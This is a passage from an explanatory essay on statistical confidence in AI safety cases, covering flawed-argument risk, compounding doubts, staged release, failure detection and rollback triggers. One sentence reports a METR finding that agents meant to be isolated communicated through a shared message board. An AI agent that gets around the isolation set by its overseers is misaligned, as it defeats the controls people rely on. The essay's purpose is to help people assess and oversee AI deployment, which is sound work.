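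So there was a flaw but no danger, which matters for the least certain number in the formula, the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues calculated that if the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, this number would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a value that low without a substantive argument. Most flawed safety proofs about colliders may well concern things that are safe anyway, which would support a low value, but this is less reassuring for a system that people deliberately try to misuse.

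Some scientists have quoted probabilities far lower than any argument could support. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at a conference in Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Mangano's written analysis with Steven Giddings is more useful because it combines three arguments. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and charged black holes from natural collisions would already have done damage. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter or similar black holes from natural collisions would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a million.

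Critics have said that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no known mechanism connects dropping a pencil to a catastrophe, so not dropping it is just as likely to cause one. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong and the report's figure of 10⁻⁹ was right, the combined estimate would be about 10⁻⁷.

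### How confidence falls through an AI safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated confidence for a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim is that if people use AI for a new kind of attack, the developer will detect it and take the model offline within seven days. This depends on three smaller claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five days, and the model goes offline within one more day. Each of these needs evidence and a supporting assumption, and another assumption links the three claims, so seven items all have to hold.

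Multiplying illustrative confidences of 60% to 90% in each item gives about 17% confidence in the whole claim. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, which total 150% here, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. By either method, 95% confidence overall would require about 99.3% in each item. A full safety case might have 100 items, and would then require about 99.95% in each. For that many items, the assistant's figure of 99.9% overall would require about 99.999% in each.

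Multiplying the confidences assumes that the items are independent. These aren't, because the same team and budget may be responsible for all three tasks, so the true confidence could be higher than the product. Barrett and colleagues say that adding the doubts also assumes independence, but that method is an application of Boole's inequality, which holds however the items are related.

Both methods calculate a lower confidence when a developer states a previously hidden assumption, even though the argument is no weaker. Assurance 2.0 lets analysts adjust the result upwards by hand, but this makes the result hard for others to reproduce. A better way to raise confidence is to find a second line of argument that relies on different evidence.

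The individual confidences are also hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues suggest having language models play a panel of experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate, since models with similar training may share mistaken opinions. The researchers conclude that it is still unclear whether any practical method can reach the confidence that catastrophic harms would require.

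Premises that look like routine engineering can also be false. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on a shared message board.

### One doubt shared by every query

Over many queries, doubt behaves differently from ordinary chance, because the claimed bound is either true for all of them or false for all of them. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a model's failure rate is 10⁻⁹ and a 1% chance that it is 10⁻³. If the lower rate is correct, a million queries will almost certainly bring no failures. If the higher rate is correct, they will bring about 1,000. Here is how this compares with independent failures at the same average rate:

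| A million queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of 10⁻⁹ (99% likely) or 10⁻³ (1% likely) | 10 | 1.1% |
| Independent failures at a known rate of 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 99.995% |

Strigini and Wright prove a general version of this. If all we know is the average of the possible failure rates, treating that average as the true rate gives the lowest possible chance of surviving n uses without a failure. Wider uncertainty around the same average can only raise that chance, so a system can look better because people know less about it. In one of their comparisons, a system with a well-known failure rate of 10⁻⁴ has a 90.5% chance of surviving 1,000 uses. A system with an average rate of 10⁻², a hundred times worse, has almost a 99% chance if it is nearly certain to be either perfect or useless.

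This is an advantage when the first failure ends the system's service, which is the case Strigini and Wright mainly study. But it doesn't help the assistant's operator, who limits the expected number of failures, because that number depends only on the average rate. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the assistant's bound of 10⁻¹² is false and the rate is actually 10⁻⁶. The chance of at least one severe failure in a year is about 31% with or without this doubt, but the expected number rises from 0.365 to about 365. A safety case that gave only the chance of any failure would leave out almost all of the risk.

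The same doubt about the failure rate applies to every query the model handles, so sending it more queries doesn't average the doubt out. If ten separately developed models each handled a tenth of the million queries, and each had its own 1% chance of the higher rate, the expected number of failures would still be 10. There would be a 9.6% chance that at least one model had the higher rate, but a single such model would cause about 100 failures instead of 1,000. If the models had similar training data and their developers had relied on the same tests, one mistake could give all ten the higher rate, and most of this benefit would disappear.

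One advantage of a shared failure rate is that each success is evidence about all later queries, because they run on the same model.

### Releasing in stages

An operator can use that evidence by releasing the system to a few users first. Bishop and colleagues calculated how the worst case improves as failure-free uses accumulate. This table starts from a bound of 0.0005 and shows the probability of failure on the next use that an expert can defend:

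| Failure-free uses | 90% initial confidence | 99% initial confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

The improvement is fast because a very bad system would soon fail. One success rules out a system that always fails. Fifty successes in a row practically rule out one that fails half the time, and the most damaging possibility left is a failure rate of about 1 in 50. When δ is small, the doubt adds roughly δ/(2.7N) to ε after N failure-free uses.

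The result never falls below ε, however long the system runs, because the expert's claim allows the rate to be exactly ε. It can go lower if the expert gives some probability to the system having no faults. That assumption might suit a simple program with a formal proof, but hardly a language model. An expert who starts with more doubt also needs a longer record of accident-free use to overcome it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini start from 80% confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁵, and need about 1,000 accident-free uses to defend even 10⁻⁴.

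For the assistant, the rule suggests growing in proportion to experience. If the operator has seen N failure-free queries and lets the total grow tenfold, the next 9N queries add about 9N × δ/(2.7N), or 3.3δ, expected failures because of the doubt. N cancels out, so each tenfold step costs the same. With δ = 10⁻³, that is 0.0033 severe failures. Going from 1,000 queries to a trillion takes nine steps and adds about 0.03, which is within the yearly limit of 0.1. If the operator released the assistant to everyone at once, with a fallback of 10⁻³, the doubt would add 365,000 expected failures in the first year. (These figures exclude the 0.365 a year that ε itself allows, which staged release can't reduce.)

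The first 1,000 queries need separate protection, because nothing yet rules out a very high failure rate. The operator could have staff check each answer before a user sees it.

Ordinary staged releases begin with far more traffic. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a company that first gives a new version to 1% to 5% of its traffic and watches measures such as the error rate. That is sensible when a failure only annoys a customer, but for the assistant, 1% is 10 million queries a day. With the same doubt and fallback, the expected number of severe failures on the first day would be 10, which is the allowance for a century.

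A staged plan can also limit the period each safety claim covers. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping" for self-driving vehicles. Developers calculate a cautious estimate of the chance that the vehicles will operate without failure over a limited future period, release them on that basis, and then use the experience to support a stronger claim about the next period.

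### What can go wrong with the count

These calculations are valid only if early use is representative of later use. The first users of an AI system are often enthusiasts, employees or paying customers, while serious attackers may wait until the system can reach more people or more valuable accounts. Even if the operator chose early users at random from the whole population, early use wouldn't include jailbreaks that hadn't been invented yet.

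Someone also has to notice the failures. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) has a separate name for the phase in which nobody has observed a type of harm, and treats it as "absence of evidence" because detection and reporting may be poor. If the operator learns of only one severe failure in 100, a million apparently clean queries provide about as much evidence as 10,000 queries in which the operator would notice every severe failure. Harm may also be delayed, since a person who gets help with a weapon may not use it for months. If the operator waited three months after each of the nine steps, the release would take more than two years, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model.

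The third requirement is that test results are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied an assessor who is slightly unsure that they are. In their example, the assessor gives a 5% chance that a success is more likely after another success. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's cautious confidence in the bound rises to a peak and then falls towards zero.

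It falls because a very long run of successes has two explanations. The system may be reliable, or the testing may be flawed, either because the tests were all easy in the same way or because the judge missed every failure. In the extreme case where all results are the same, a system with a failure rate just above 10⁻⁴ has an almost 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. More tests of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, so the assessor has to check the tests themselves. For the assistant, a million queries from one company's automated software may be little better as evidence than a few hundred varied queries.

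Finally, the system has to stay the same. The safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. AI products rarely meet that requirement for long. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that suppliers release new model versions, companies adjust their prompts, and the documents the system draws on change.

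*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) considers the standard's rule too strict, because a small change rarely ruins a system. It lets experience with the old version count if the developer can argue, with a stated confidence, that the new one is no worse. The argument is strongest for an added safeguard that can only stop dangerous actions, since the new system then fails only where the old one would have failed too. A filter that only blocks the assistant's answers nearly meets this condition, although blocking an answer could hurt someone in a crisis. It is much harder to argue that a retrained model is no worse, because retraining can change any answer.

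### When to stop

The operator should write the rules for stopping a staged release before the first stage, because once a failure has happened, people who want the release to continue will find reasons not to count it. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends automatic criteria for expanding a release and automatic triggers for reversing it, such as a leak of private data or an unusual pattern in the tools an agent uses. It also recommends retesting the system when its pattern of use changes.

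One confirmed severe failure should be enough to shut the assistant down, since it equals ten years' allowance. But the operator shouldn't wait for one, because at full traffic a fault that affects one query in 1,000 causes almost 700 failures a minute, or about a million a day. The operator therefore needs triggers that respond to less serious events, such as a dangerous answer that a filter caught. It also has to keep each stage small enough that the failures before the shutdown would be tolerable.

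Salako and Muhammad explain that when a developer fixes a fault after a failure, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing than to discard the record and start counting again from zero. They compare the total number of uses needed to claim a 99% chance that software will handle its next 46 uses without failing. An assessor who at first considers every failure rate equally likely needs 4,602 uses if none fails, 9,229 if one fails and 13,855 if two fail. Under one of their more cautious sets of assumptions, the totals are 46,861, 52,320 and 75,760. A developer who restarts the count needs only another 4,602 uses without a failure, however many failures came before. With enough attempts, even an unreliable system will eventually have a run that long by luck.

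Stopping a release also requires a system to go back to, usually the previous model. That model's record still counts as evidence if the operator has kept it running under similar conditions. If people have come to depend on the assistant in emergencies, switching it off entirely could cause severe failures, so the operator should test the fallback service before the release begins.
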